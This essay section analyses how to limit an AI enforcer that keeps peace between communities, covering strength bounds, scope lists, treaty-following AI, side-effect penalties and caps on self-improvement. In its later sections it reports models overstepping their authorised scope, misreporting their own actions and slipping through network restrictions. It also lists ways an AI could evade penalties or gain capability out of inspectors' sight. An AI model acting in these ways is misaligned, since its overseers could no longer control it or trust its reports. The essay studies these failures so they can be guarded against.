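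Outsiders also have to tell real misconduct from false accusations. If the enforcer punishes Upstream for locking its gates, Upstream has a motive to claim that Downstream has captured the enforcer. The other communities can't side with every community that makes such a claim, or no sanction could be enforced. They need records they can examine themselves, and at least some of those records must come from sources other than the enforcer.

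### Agreeing to resist

Even when every community can see the enforcer's misconduct, each may wait for the others to act. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 2005) studies this problem in federations, where the centre needs enough authority to provide common goods and police the states, but not so much that it takes over. It calls a federation self-enforcing if the centre and the states both have an incentive to keep to the bargain.

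A 1997 draft of the same paper sets out a simple version as a repeated game. In every round, each state either pays the centre 1 or withholds it. The centre fines the states it catches withholding, and they all pay if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 1, which is the deterrence condition again. The centre then decides how much of each payment to spend on public goods for the states, such as defence, and keeps the rest.

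Suppose the centre collects 1 from each state in every round and spends x of it, and that a payment of 1 in the next round is worth d today. A centre that behaves keeps 1 − x per state in every round, which is worth (1 − x)/(1 − d) in total. If it takes everything, it gets 1 per state once, and then the states leave. The centre therefore does at least as well by behaving as long as x is no greater than d. If d is 0.9, for example, the states have to let the centre keep at least a tenth of the money, because otherwise it will take everything.

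If public goods are worth twice what they cost, a state gains from belonging to the federation as long as x is above 0.5, so any x between 0.5 and 0.9 can last indefinitely. Each state's gain per round rises from zero at 0.5 to 0.8 at 0.9. The same states with the same centre could end up at either value, depending on what each expects the others to put up with.

A constitution can settle those expectations. If the states agree beforehand that they will all leave whenever x falls below 0.9, the centre has a reason to keep it from falling that far. The enforcer's limits can also serve as a trigger of this kind. A cap of 10,000 armed machines is a much better trigger than a rule against abusing power, because communities will disagree about what counts as abuse, but an inspector can count machines and every community knows that the others have heard the count. This can make a resource cap worth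 having even if the enforcer would be safe with twice as many machines.

The draft's second version adds a penalty for leaving, such as the risk that the centre will attack states that secede. Giving the centre more power improves public goods but also raises this penalty, so the centre can keep more for itself. The centre takes the most from the states that would find it hardest to leave. An enforcer that abused its position would probably start the same way, with isolated or unpopular communities. De Figueiredo and Weingast also found that the penalty is higher when the centre designs the federation than when the states do, which is an argument for having the communities, rather than the enforcer's builders, write its limits.

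In their model, the states punish the centre by withdrawing their money. An enforcer that doesn't need the communities' money would be unaffected, so the communities would have to be able to fight it, which is harder to organise. If every community gains 10 when a revolt succeeds, whether or not it joined, and loses 20 when it joins one that fails, it will join only if it thinks the chance of success is above two thirds. Even then it may prefer to let its neighbours do the fighting, so a revolt that would certainly succeed if everyone joined may never begin.

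The enforcer could make this worse by publishing the order in which it will punish rebels. With an ordered list, a few sanctions can deter a hundred violators, and the communities near the top would be discouraged from moving first. The list is less reliable against a revolt, because a big enough one leaves nobody to carry out the punishments. But the communities would still have to move at the same moment, so they would need to agree on the signal in advance and have a way of talking to each other that the enforcer can't cut off.

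Shared resentment of an enforcer is not enough to make communities resist it together. The 1997 draft discusses the nullification crisis under President Andrew Jackson, in which South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Other southern states also disliked the tariffs, but none joined in. South Carolina backed down in 1833, after Congress lowered the tariffs and authorised Jackson to use force.

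### The permitted range of strength

De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, point out that guarding against a centre that is too strong makes it more likely to be too weak, and vice versa. A simple model can show when there is a level of strength at which an enforcer avoids both dangers. The model is only an illustration, since it treats strength as one number and assumes that the strengths of allies add up.

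Let E be the strength of the enforcer, M the strength of the strongest community, and T the total strength of all the communities, including the strongest. One side can count on beating another if it is at least a times as strong. The communities that would actually join a coalition against a misbehaving enforcer hold a share q of the total. To deter the strongest community, the enforcer needs

E ≥ aM

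For the coalition to overrule the enforcer, qT must be at least aE, so

E ≤ qT/a

These two limits leave a permitted range for E only if aM is no greater than qT/a, or

M/T ≤ q/a²

The enforcer must be at least a times as strong as the strongest community, and the coalition that checks it must be at least a times as strong as the enforcer, so the coalition must be at least a² times as strong as the strongest community. If a is 1.5 and communities with half the total strength would join the coalition, the strongest community can hold at most 0.5/2.25 of the total, or about 22 percent.

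If 20 communities each have a strength of 1, the enforcer needs a strength of at least 1.5. Ten communities together can overrule it if its strength is at most 6.7.

| Strength of the leading community | Its share of the total | Minimum for the enforcer | Maximum if half the strength joins | Maximum if a quarter joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
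| 3 | 14% | 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 17% | 6.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 21% | 7.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 24% | 9.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

The range disappears when the strongest community reaches a strength of about 5.4, because any enforcer that can deter it is then too strong for communities with half the world's strength to overrule. If communities with only a quarter of the total strength would join in overruling the enforcer, the range disappears at about 2.4, when the strongest community holds 11 percent of the total. Lacking a reliable way to organise resistance can therefore do as much harm as a large rise in inequality between communities.

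The number of communities also matters. If the communities are equal and half of them are willing to join, there must be at least five. If only a quarter are willing, there must be at least nine, and with exactly nine, only one enforcer strength is permissible.

The result depends heavily on a. If half of the communities' combined strength joins against the enforcer, the strongest community's maximum share is 35 percent when a is 1.2 and 12.5 percent when a is 2. An old military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If that were right for both kinds of fight, the maximum share would be below 6 percent, and with 20 equal communities the enforcer would need to have between 3 and 3.3 times the strength of one community.

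The table also relies on a favorable assumption, that the leading community is as likely to join the coalition as any other. If the leader stays out and half of the others' strength joins, the maximum for the enforcer stays at 6.3 and the range closes when the leader's strength reaches 4.2. The range closes much sooner if the leader has captured the enforcer, because the coalition then has to beat both. An enforcer needs at least 1.5 times the leader's strength to deter it, so the two together have at least 2.5 times the leader's strength. A coalition with half of the others' strength could beat them only while the leader's strength is below about 2.5. This may be the most realistic case, since the strongest community is probably in the best position to capture the enforcer.

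The designers still have to choose a strength within this range. An enforcer near the bottom could not deter the leading community if that community were slightly stronger than expected, and the communities could not overrule an enforcer near the top if slightly fewer of them joined than expected. In the example with 20 equal communities, a strength of about 3.2 protects about equally against both mistakes. The enforcer could still deter a community twice as strong as expected, and a coalition half the expected size could still overrule it.

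The same arithmetic applies to groups of violators. At the top of its range, the enforcer has a third of the communities' combined strength. It can count on beating any group with up to 22 percent of that total, while a group with half can count on beating it. Between those sizes, neither side can be confident of winning, so an alliance with 35 percent that attacked its neighbours might start a long war.

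A majority alliance could ignore the enforcer and divide up everyone else's land, because a majority that can stop a rogue enforcer can also stop a faithful one. Making the enforcer strong enough to prevent this would remove the majority's check on it. A limited enforcer can protect communities from a violent minority, but people in a minority would still depend on the majority not to turn on them.

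### Clark and Sohn's Peace Force

During the Cold War, the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn produced an unusually detailed plan for a capped enforcer staffed by people. In *World Peace through World Law*, they proposed to disarm every country and give the United Nations an armed force of its own. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes the proposal as a carefully drafted series of amendments to the UN Charter. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, brought it up to date with these rules:

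- The standing force has between 600,000 and 1.2 million volunteers, with up to 2.4 million more in reserve.
- No country's nationals may make up more than 5 percent of either part, of its land, sea or air branch, or of a branch's officers.
- No unit of more than a hundred people may come from a single country.
- The force has bases in 11 to 20 regions, each of which holds 5 to 10 percent of the standing troops and a similar share of the arms stocks and factories.
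- It may not possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
- Except in self-defence, it may act only when the UN General Assembly or its Executive Council has authorised it.

The original was stricter about nationality. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), a sharply critical article, Clark and Sohn set the limit for each country at 3 percent. They also barred nationals of the twelve most populous countries from the top command and banned bases in those countries.

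Most of these rules guard against capture, and they would probably help. A government that told its citizens in the force to desert or mutiny could remove at most one soldier in twenty. A government that seized all the bases in its region would get at most a tenth of the standing force. In the model, the permitted range closes early if a leading community captures the whole enforcer, so a rule that limits capture to a tenth is valuable. An AI enforcer has no nationalities to mix, but its designers could keep its machines in separate places to limit how much of it one community could seize.

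The plan offers much less on the upper limit. If all soldiers are equally good and a is 1.5, a force of 1.2 million can overpower a national force of up to 800,000, and a coalition needs 1.8 million to overpower it. With the whole reserve, these figures become 2.4 million and 5.4 million. The cap is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the forces the disarmed countries keep for internal order, so it doesn't guarantee that they could raise 5.4 million. In an extreme emergency, the Assembly may even increase the force beyond the cap. The real check is therefore the Assembly's authority over the force, which works only if the soldiers obey it.

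Disarmament doesn't solve this problem. If every community gives up the same fraction of its strength, M and T fall together and the strongest community's share stays the same. Hidden weapons also matter more. Suppose 20 equal communities each cut their strength from 1 to 0.1, but one of them secretly keeps an extra 1. That community then has 37 percent of the total, above the limit of 22 percent. If nobody had disarmed, the same secret weapons would have given it 10 percent.

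The Harvard Crimson's *U.N. Police Force With Atom Power Favored by Sohn* (1955) reports that Sohn wanted the UN force to have enough atomic weapons to offset any that large powers might hide from inspectors. Such a force would meet the lower limit, but disarmed countries could hardly overrule it. The rules of 2020 take the opposite approach, so a country that hid a bomb might be able to defy the force.

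The 1965 article discussed a similar American disarmament proposal from 1962, under which no state could have challenged the peace force. Its author argued that such a force could not depend on states for factories or materials, because a state could cripple it by withholding them. That doesn't follow if no state provides more than a small part of the supplies. No state could then cripple the force alone, but many could together, which is what a limited enforcer needs.

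The author also wondered why a force meant to be stronger than everyone else needed its main bases on "easily defensible islands or peninsulas". Sohn had suggested Malta, Iceland and Ceylon, among others. Such bases make more sense for a force that a coalition is meant to be able to defeat, but they would protect it from a justified coalition as well as from one treacherous government.

According to the same article, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling suggested basing the force inside the large industrial countries instead. There it could stop rearmament quickly, but its hosts could surround it just as quickly. Moving the bases would change both of the enforcer's limits even if the force stayed the same size.

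### What one number for strength leaves out

In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for such a force, and wrote that it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. His force would face industrial countries that had given up their nuclear weapons but still knew how to make them. The lower limit on its strength therefore depends on how much strength a country could build up before the force arrived. Two countries with equal armies could take very different amounts of force to deter.

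An internal check can take away strength that an enforcer needs for its job. Schelling mentions in a note that a distrustful political authority might appoint several generals who command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion. According to ancient historians, Rome was using this arrangement when Hannibal destroyed its army at Cannae.

Attack and defence also require different margins. If the enforcer needs a margin of a₁ to overcome a community and the coalition needs a₂ to overcome the enforcer, the condition becomes M/T ≤ q/(a₁a₂). Communities that only have to hold out at home might need an a₂ of only 1. With a₁ at 1.5 and half the total strength joining the coalition, this raises the strongest community's maximum share from 22 to 33 percent. But communities that only held out could not overrule or correct the enforcer, which would keep its bases and machines.

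Some kinds of strength can't be added together. Bloomfield (1963), in *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World*, complained that disarmament planners had prepared for a great war between two superpowers and neglected small conflicts, ambiguous enemies and local policing. A force that can defeat any army may be no use against smugglers. An enforcer might also have few weapons but be able to shut down every community's power grid and communications. The communities' combined military strength would then matter little, because their armies would never come together. The enforcer has to stay below the upper limit in every kind of strength that could decide the conflict alone.

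Speed matters because the enforcer can act immediately, while a coalition takes time to assemble. Suppose an enforcer with a strength of 6.7 attacks 20 communities, each with a strength of 1, one at a time and loses little in each fight. Beating it takes a combined strength of 10, so once it has defeated eleven communities, the other nine can't stop it together. An enforcer with a strength of 3 would have to defeat sixteen to be safe from the rest, but it would still be dangerous if it could do so in a week.

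Finally, human soldiers can refuse orders. The 1965 article mentions that in 1961 the French government disbanded its Foreign Legion's paratrooper battalions because they were disobedient and might mutiny. This unreliability protects the public, since a human army loses much of its strength when its commander orders something the soldiers find appalling. Madison's 30,000 regulars, for example, would have had to fire on their own relatives. Machines under an AI's direct control would carry out such orders, so the AI needs a lower cap than a human army of the same fighting strength.

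## Limiting what the enforcer may act on

An enforcer can stay well within its permitted strength and still meddle. If it is strong enough to stop a raid by the strongest community, it is also strong enough to close a school in any of the others, and few neighbours would go to war over a school. Designers can try to prevent this with a scope limit, which lists the matters the enforcer may act on and the means it may use. The list has to be closed, meaning that the enforcer may not do anything it leaves out, however useful.

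The list has to cover what communities may not do to one another, what the enforcer may do about it, and what has to happen first. This short specimen is only an illustration:

- Prohibited acts: No community may (1) send armed people or armed machines into another community's territory without its consent, (2) physically stop an adult from leaving for a community that has agreed to take her, or (3) make or keep any pathogen named in the annex.
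- Permitted means: The enforcer may (a) watch borders and inspect laboratories that buy materials named in the annex, (b) block or disable weapons and vehicles that are taking part in a prohibited act, and (c) freeze a violator's funds, up to twice the damage done.
- Triggers: The enforcer may use (b) only while two independent sets of sensors show a prohibited act in progress, and (c) only after judges from uninvolved communities have found a violation.
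- Closing rule: The enforcer may do nothing else, even to make these tasks easier.

Without the closing rule, an enforcer ordered to watch the borders might decide to run the telephone network as well, because that would help it watch them. The triggers keep it from acting too early, which it might otherwise do because an invader's vehicles are easier to disable in the garage than at the border, and closing the factory that makes them is easier still.

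### Wording that is too broad or too tight

Suppose the drafters had told the enforcer to "prevent threats to the framework". Upstream's schools teach that Downstream is wicked. Children who learn this may grow up hostile, and hostile adults may support a war, so the lessons would count as a threat. By similar reasoning, so would a high birth rate, a new religion and a chemistry laboratory. A campaign to replace the enforcer would count too, since the framework depends on the enforcer. An enforcer could reach all these conclusions in good faith. Adding the word "serious" or "imminent" helps only if someone other than the enforcer decides which threats qualify.

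A tight list fails in the opposite way, by leaving serious harms off the list. The specimen bans Upstream from sending an armed party to seize Downstream's reservoir but allows it to dam the river that fills the reservoir. Upstream may also take the house and savings of anyone who leaves, as long as it doesn't lock its gates. A pathogen too new to be in the annex is legal. The drafters could close each of these gaps if they thought of it in time, but the communities with the most to gain will search for gaps harder than the drafters did.

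States have exploited gaps like these. Japan signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, but in 1931 it occupied Manchuria without declaring war and called the fighting an incident. The drafters of the UN Charter closed that gap in 1945 by banning "the threat or use of force" instead. Brazil wanted the ban to cover economic pressure too, but the other delegations refused. Lawyers still argue about which cyberattacks the ban covers.

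For most violations, it is safer to make the list too narrow than too broad. If the list omits a kind of harm, communities can do it until the others amend the list, but a vague power may be hard to take back once the enforcer is used to exercising it. The exception is an act so destructive that nobody would be left to amend the list. Such acts may be worth describing more broadly, for example as making any self-spreading agent that could kill millions, while keeping narrow limits on the means the enforcer may use.

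### How Congress outgrew its list

The United States has used a closed list of powers for more than two centuries. Article I of its Constitution lists what Congress may do, and the Tenth Amendment reserves everything else to the states or the people. One of the listed powers is to regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court read this clause fairly narrowly in some early cases. In 1895 it held that refining sugar was manufacturing and not commerce, and in 1918 it struck down a federal ban on sending the products of child labour across state lines.

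By *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court had changed its approach. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat but sowed 23, and the government imposed a penalty of $117.11. Filburn usually sold some of his wheat and used the rest on his farm as feed, flour and seed. He thought Congress had no power to regulate the wheat he used himself. The Court disagreed unanimously, because a farmer who uses his own wheat doesn't buy any. Although one farm made no noticeable difference to the national market, all such farms together did. Almost any activity affects commerce if enough people do it, and for the next half-century the Court found very little beyond the commerce power.

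The Supreme Court partly reversed course in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). Alfonso Lopez, a high-school student in San Antonio, had brought a handgun to school, which a 1990 law made a federal crime. The government argued that violence near schools raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened students learn less and become less productive workers. By five votes to four, the Court struck the law down, because the same argument would have let Congress regulate practically anything. Congress then passed the law again, adding that the gun must have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, as nearly every gun does. In 2005 the Court relied on *Wickard* to let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

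The reasoning in *Wickard* is hard to guard against because home-grown wheat does affect the price. An AI better than lawyers at tracing causes would find more connections of this kind, and they would be just as real. Drafters could forbid the enforcer to add acts together, so that each act has to meet the definition on its own. But then a community could send ten thousand trespassers across a border and the enforcer couldn't act, because each trespass would be too harmless to meet the definition.

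The judges in these cases also belonged to the government whose powers they were defining. The communities need to choose who interprets an enforcer's scope, and the enforcer must not be able to replace those interpreters.

Some of the growth met a real need. Congress proposed a child-labour amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it, and in 1941 the Court overruled its 1918 decision instead. In 1964 Congress used the commerce power to ban racial segregation in hotels and restaurants. This history suggests that a list is more likely to grow by reinterpretation when it is very hard to amend, though one constitution can't prove that every list grows.

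### Limiting scope but not strength

Some writers would let an AI act on very few things but allow it to be as powerful as possible. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a "gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. It would begin by spreading ideas that favour human self-determination. If some researchers persisted, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by using nanotechnology to erase their memories of it. Tegmark restricted the gatekeeper's goal but not its means, so it could erase memories secretly because that is less disruptive than a police raid. He also noted that such an AI would do nothing to stop people from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct.

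*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum essay by an AI alignment researcher, gives a superintelligent AI a longer list of things to prevent. The AI would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and would be so strong that a warning should usually be enough. It would keep its lead by preventing or auditing rival superintelligences. The essay first describes the AI's remit as "narrowly scoped to maintain world peace", but later extends it to preventing premature claims to space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations. The remit of Alexander's UniGov grew in much the same way.

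Readers of the essay doubted that anyone could define the rules. One asked whether squatting is violence, and what the AI should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. Another pointed out that most negotiating tactics exploit some kind of leverage, so a ban on underhanded ones would be very vague. A third thought a global monopoly on force was "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred several watchmen with separate territories that people could move between freely.

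The essay offers two ways of settling unclear cases. A group of people could rule on them, like a court, or the AI could simulate a panel of people and follow its verdict. The second method leaves the AI interpreting its own powers. The essay also suggests dividing the work between systems, so that one decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the remit, and a third carries it out. That would help protect against an error in one system, but less against an error that all of them learned from the same training.

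### A nightwatchman in every star system

The research group Forethought makes the most developed case for an enforcer with a short list of rules and overwhelming strength, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). It imagines people settling other stars and galaxies and living there under whatever rules they like. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. They would then have to send an expedition that took a lot of resources, and each would rather stay at home and strengthen its own defences. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and prevent violations, because punishment would come far too late.

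According to a note to the proposal, past empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so delays between even neighbouring star systems would be far longer than those empires faced.

Forethought is more concerned about three kinds of harm from a single rogue star system than about conquest, since defence may be easier than attack in space. Settlers might race to claim resources and waste a large part of them on faster probes. They might create suffering on an enormous scale. Or they might find a way to destroy everything within reach, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's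 estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately.

Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore have to carry a superintelligent nightwatchman with a decisive strategic advantage in the new colony, meaning it could impose its will on everyone else there combined. It would monitor industry and the creation of new AIs, stop prohibited acts before they happened, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Its code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Legitimate authorities could update the code, for instance after a vote. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between star systems and collect taxes, but would otherwise let people govern themselves.

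Distance is a good reason to put an enforcer in every star system, but it doesn't follow that the enforcer must be stronger than everyone who lives there. If twenty equal communities share a star, half of them could overrule a limited enforcer, just as they could on Earth. The argument for such a strong enforcer is much better when one community fills the whole system. Nobody nearby could then correct an enforcer strong enough to deter that community, and a call for help would take years to arrive.

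The scale of the possible harm is a better reason for overwhelming strength. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. If people settle a billion galaxies with a million star systems in each, the chance of failure in any one system must be far below one in 10¹⁵. An enforcer that its neighbours can overrule will never be that reliable, because they might overrule it for a bad reason. But only harms that spread from one system to all the others require such a standard, and vacuum decay, one such harm, may be physically impossible.

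Forethought acknowledges drawbacks, calling the launch of the nightwatchmen a lock-in event. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too minimal or too easy to change would let rogue actors evade or rewrite it. Even with a good procedure for updating the code, updates will eventually stop reaching distant settlements because of the expansion of the universe, and those settlements will have to keep the last version they received.

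The nightwatchmen might also all share a flaw. Forethought suggests using different designs but warns that each new design is another chance for a mistake. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. With one design, the chance that every nightwatchman is faulty is 1 percent. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the star systems, the chance that every nightwatchman is faulty is close to zero, but the chance that at least one design is faulty is 9.6 percent. Ten designs are better if a faulty nightwatchman harms only its own system, but worse if one unguarded system can destroy all the rest.

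The third drawback is surveillance, which might have to cover every large industrial facility. A reader of the earlier essay saw an advantage in using AI inspectors, since their operators could erase everything the inspectors had seen except the official report. Another replied that nobody would believe the searches had only one purpose, and that once a precedent for searching existed, people would be tempted to use it for other things.

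Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to others, but nothing would prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy.

The code is short, but enforcing it takes broad powers. The nightwatchman has to detect any attempt to weaken its future ability to monitor and enforce, which comes close to preventing threats to the framework. For example, it might have to decide whether a cryptography course is such an attempt.

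Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified remit. A proof could show that a program meets its specification, but somebody would still have to define "astronomical suffering" correctly, and people disagree about which beings can suffer.

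### Lacking a capability and declining to use it

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between countries, namely how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A guarantee can concern the AI's capabilities, meaning it is unable to do the harmful thing, or its propensities, meaning it is able to but won't, even if its operator asks. A scope limit by itself depends on the AI's propensities.

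Patell and Guest describe several difficulties with such guarantees. Developers do not know how to make an AI refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of the usual safety training. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that nobody had altered the AI since they last examined it. They would also have to rule out secret AIs and make sure that an approved AI would not help to build a successor that lacked the same restraint.

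Capability guarantees are also hard to make, because dangerous abilities tend to appear along with general ones and developers would have to remove them deliberately. Even an AI that never designs a weapon might make discoveries that somebody else uses to build one.

An enforcer has a narrower job than a general research assistant, which makes it easier to leave abilities out. Its border sensors could have a range of a few kilometres, and its patrol machines could be too large to enter a house. It would then have difficulty policing family life even if it came to think it should. Where a matter is permanently outside the enforcer's scope, designers should withhold the equipment needed to act on it as well as the permission.

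Recent experience gives little reason to rely on propensity alone. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain found it hard to balance that persistence against staying in scope.

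An enforcer would face the same conflict, since it has to persist against a determined violator. But the comparison is limited, because these reports give no failure rates and don't suggest that the model was trying to gain power. The model's scope also depended on what users had authorised for each task, so it probably had to guess more than an enforcer with an explicit list would. OpenAI found the problem before release, but such problems are harder to find when a model misreports its own actions.

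Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline, got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An enforcer that fought outside its scope for that long could do serious damage.

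### Treaty-following AI

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose building a treaty's limits into the AI agents that states use. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If this worked, states could trust one another's agents with less intrusive inspection. For an enforcer, the treaty would be the charter that limits its scope. Current AI models can work with legal text in ordinary language, so drafters would not have to turn every clause into code.

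Maas and Olasunkanmi are especially worried about agents that are loyal but lawless, which would break a treaty whenever they judged that doing so would serve their government. Other countries could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders or leak them to the press, and may fear prosecution. AI agents would have much less reason to hold back. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

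An agent that follows a treaty also has to interpret it. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider using the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or writing special rules, with a court or arbitrators to apply them. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's words are given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reference to purpose is risky for a scope limit. The framework is meant to keep communities from harming one another, so an enforcer could read the ban on armed machines as covering Upstream's dam. The charter could instead require the enforcer to read its own powers literally and leave unclear cases to the judges. That would prevent some cases of the enforcer expanding its powers by reinterpreting them, but only if the AI follows the instruction, so it is still a guarantee about propensity.

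### Penalties on side effects

Before language models could work with legal text, researchers looked for a formula that would keep an AI from doing more than its task required. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one of the best-known versions in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent gives each action a in a situation s the score

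R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The researchers also pick a set of other goals, which can be random, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i from then on if it first took action a. The difference between the two Q terms is how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal, compared with doing nothing. The formula adds up the sizes of these changes over all the goals, whether gains or losses, and divides by the total of the Q values for doing nothing so that the units don't matter. The number λ sets how heavily this penalty counts.

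Suppose an enforcer can stop a raid by blocking the road, for a reward of 10, or by seizing Upstream's whole arsenal, which is more certain to work and earns 12. Doing nothing earns 0 and leaves the enforcer able to score 10 on each of three other goals. Blocking the road would change those scores to 9, 10 and 11, a total change of 2. Seizing the arsenal would change them to 16, 14 and 18, a total change of 18. The penalty for each action is λ times its total change, divided by 30. If λ is 10, blocking the road is worth 9.3 after the penalty and seizing the arsenal is worth 6, so the enforcer blocks the road. If λ is 2, they are worth 9.9 and 10.8, so it seizes the arsenal. In this example, λ has to be above 3.75 to prevent the seizure and below 150 for the enforcer to act at all.

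The penalty counts gains because an agent that gathers power becomes better at achieving almost any goal. In small grid worlds, the penalty stopped agents from causing several kinds of damage that nobody had told them to avoid. Later in 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a larger set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells spread and die by simple rules. The penalty needed only one random goal for the agent to finish its tasks while avoiding many side effects. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent could escape the penalty by building a helper, because the formula measures only what the agent itself can do.

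None of these tests involved anything like policing communities, where comparing an action with doing nothing causes problems. If the enforcer does nothing, Upstream may conquer Downstream, so any effective response changes the future a great deal. A heavy penalty could therefore make the enforcer too cautious in the emergencies it exists to handle. The formula also measures changes in the enforcer's abilities, not in the communities' freedom, so it might barely penalize a ban on a village festival. Such a penalty might help keep the enforcer's methods proportionate, but it can't replace the list.

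### Weapons that fire only in response to aggression

Another approach is to build the conditions for using a weapon into the weapon itself. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, which Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. In the strictest version, a weapon can fire only in response to aggression. Some nuclear weapons are a partial precedent because they have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these locks restrict individual officers rather than the armed forces as a whole.

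Patell and Guest say other countries must be able to confirm that the weapons have the constraint, that nobody can remove it, and that the owner isn't building replacements without it. Active shields must also make up enough of the arsenal that the owner couldn't attack with the rest.

The conditions that unlock the weapons must also be hard to fake or hide. An owner that wants to attack could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side therefore has a reason to argue for trigger conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. An enforcer also protects third parties, and they could fake attacks too. Downstream could stage a raid on its own reservoir to get the enforcer to disable Upstream's vehicles. Sensors that Downstream doesn't control make this harder.

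Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, which would lock or destroy important assets if their owner attacked first. An enforcer's machines could shut down in the same way if it acted outside its scope. But a false alarm could disable the enforcer when communities needed it, and a community planning an invasion would have a strong reason to cause one.

Simpler constraints are more robust. A geofence, which stops a weapon from working outside a set area, depends only on the weapon's location, whereas a rule that it may fire only at aggressors requires a judgement about who started a fight. The enforcer's heavy machines could, for example, work only within ten kilometres of a border. They could still meet most invasions there, but they could not be used to close a school farther inland. They also could not reach people whom Upstream had locked up far from the border, so the enforcer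 would need other means for that, such as freezing Upstream's funds. A geofence would still need protection against false location signals, but communities could test it themselves by towing a machine past the line and checking whether it still worked.

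## Stopping the enforcer from improving itself

Designers base limits on the version of the enforcer that people tested. If the enforcer later becomes much smarter, it may learn to fake the location signal that keeps its patrols near the border, or persuade the judges to interpret its powers more broadly. To make the other limits last, designers need a cap on self-improvement. The cap has to cover every way the enforcer could become more capable, including those that don't change its own program.

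### Six routes to greater ability

Inspectors from the communities could watch all the main routes, but each leaves a gap.

| Route | What an outsider could measure | What would slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its own weights or code | A digital fingerprint of its files | An altered copy running somewhere else |
| Running longer or in more copies | Chips and electricity | Software that gets more work out of each chip |
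| Learning during use | The size and contents of its stored notes | A short note containing a valuable trick |
| Building tools | A register of the programs it runs | Tools it writes, uses and deletes between inspections |
| Training a successor | The computing power that training takes | A small model that learns from a large one |
| Hiring or persuading others | Payments, contracts and messages | A useful idea dropped into a conversation |

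The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the enforcer's machines run that file. One proposal is to build limits on AI into the chips, although Patell and Guest note that the technology might take several more years to develop.

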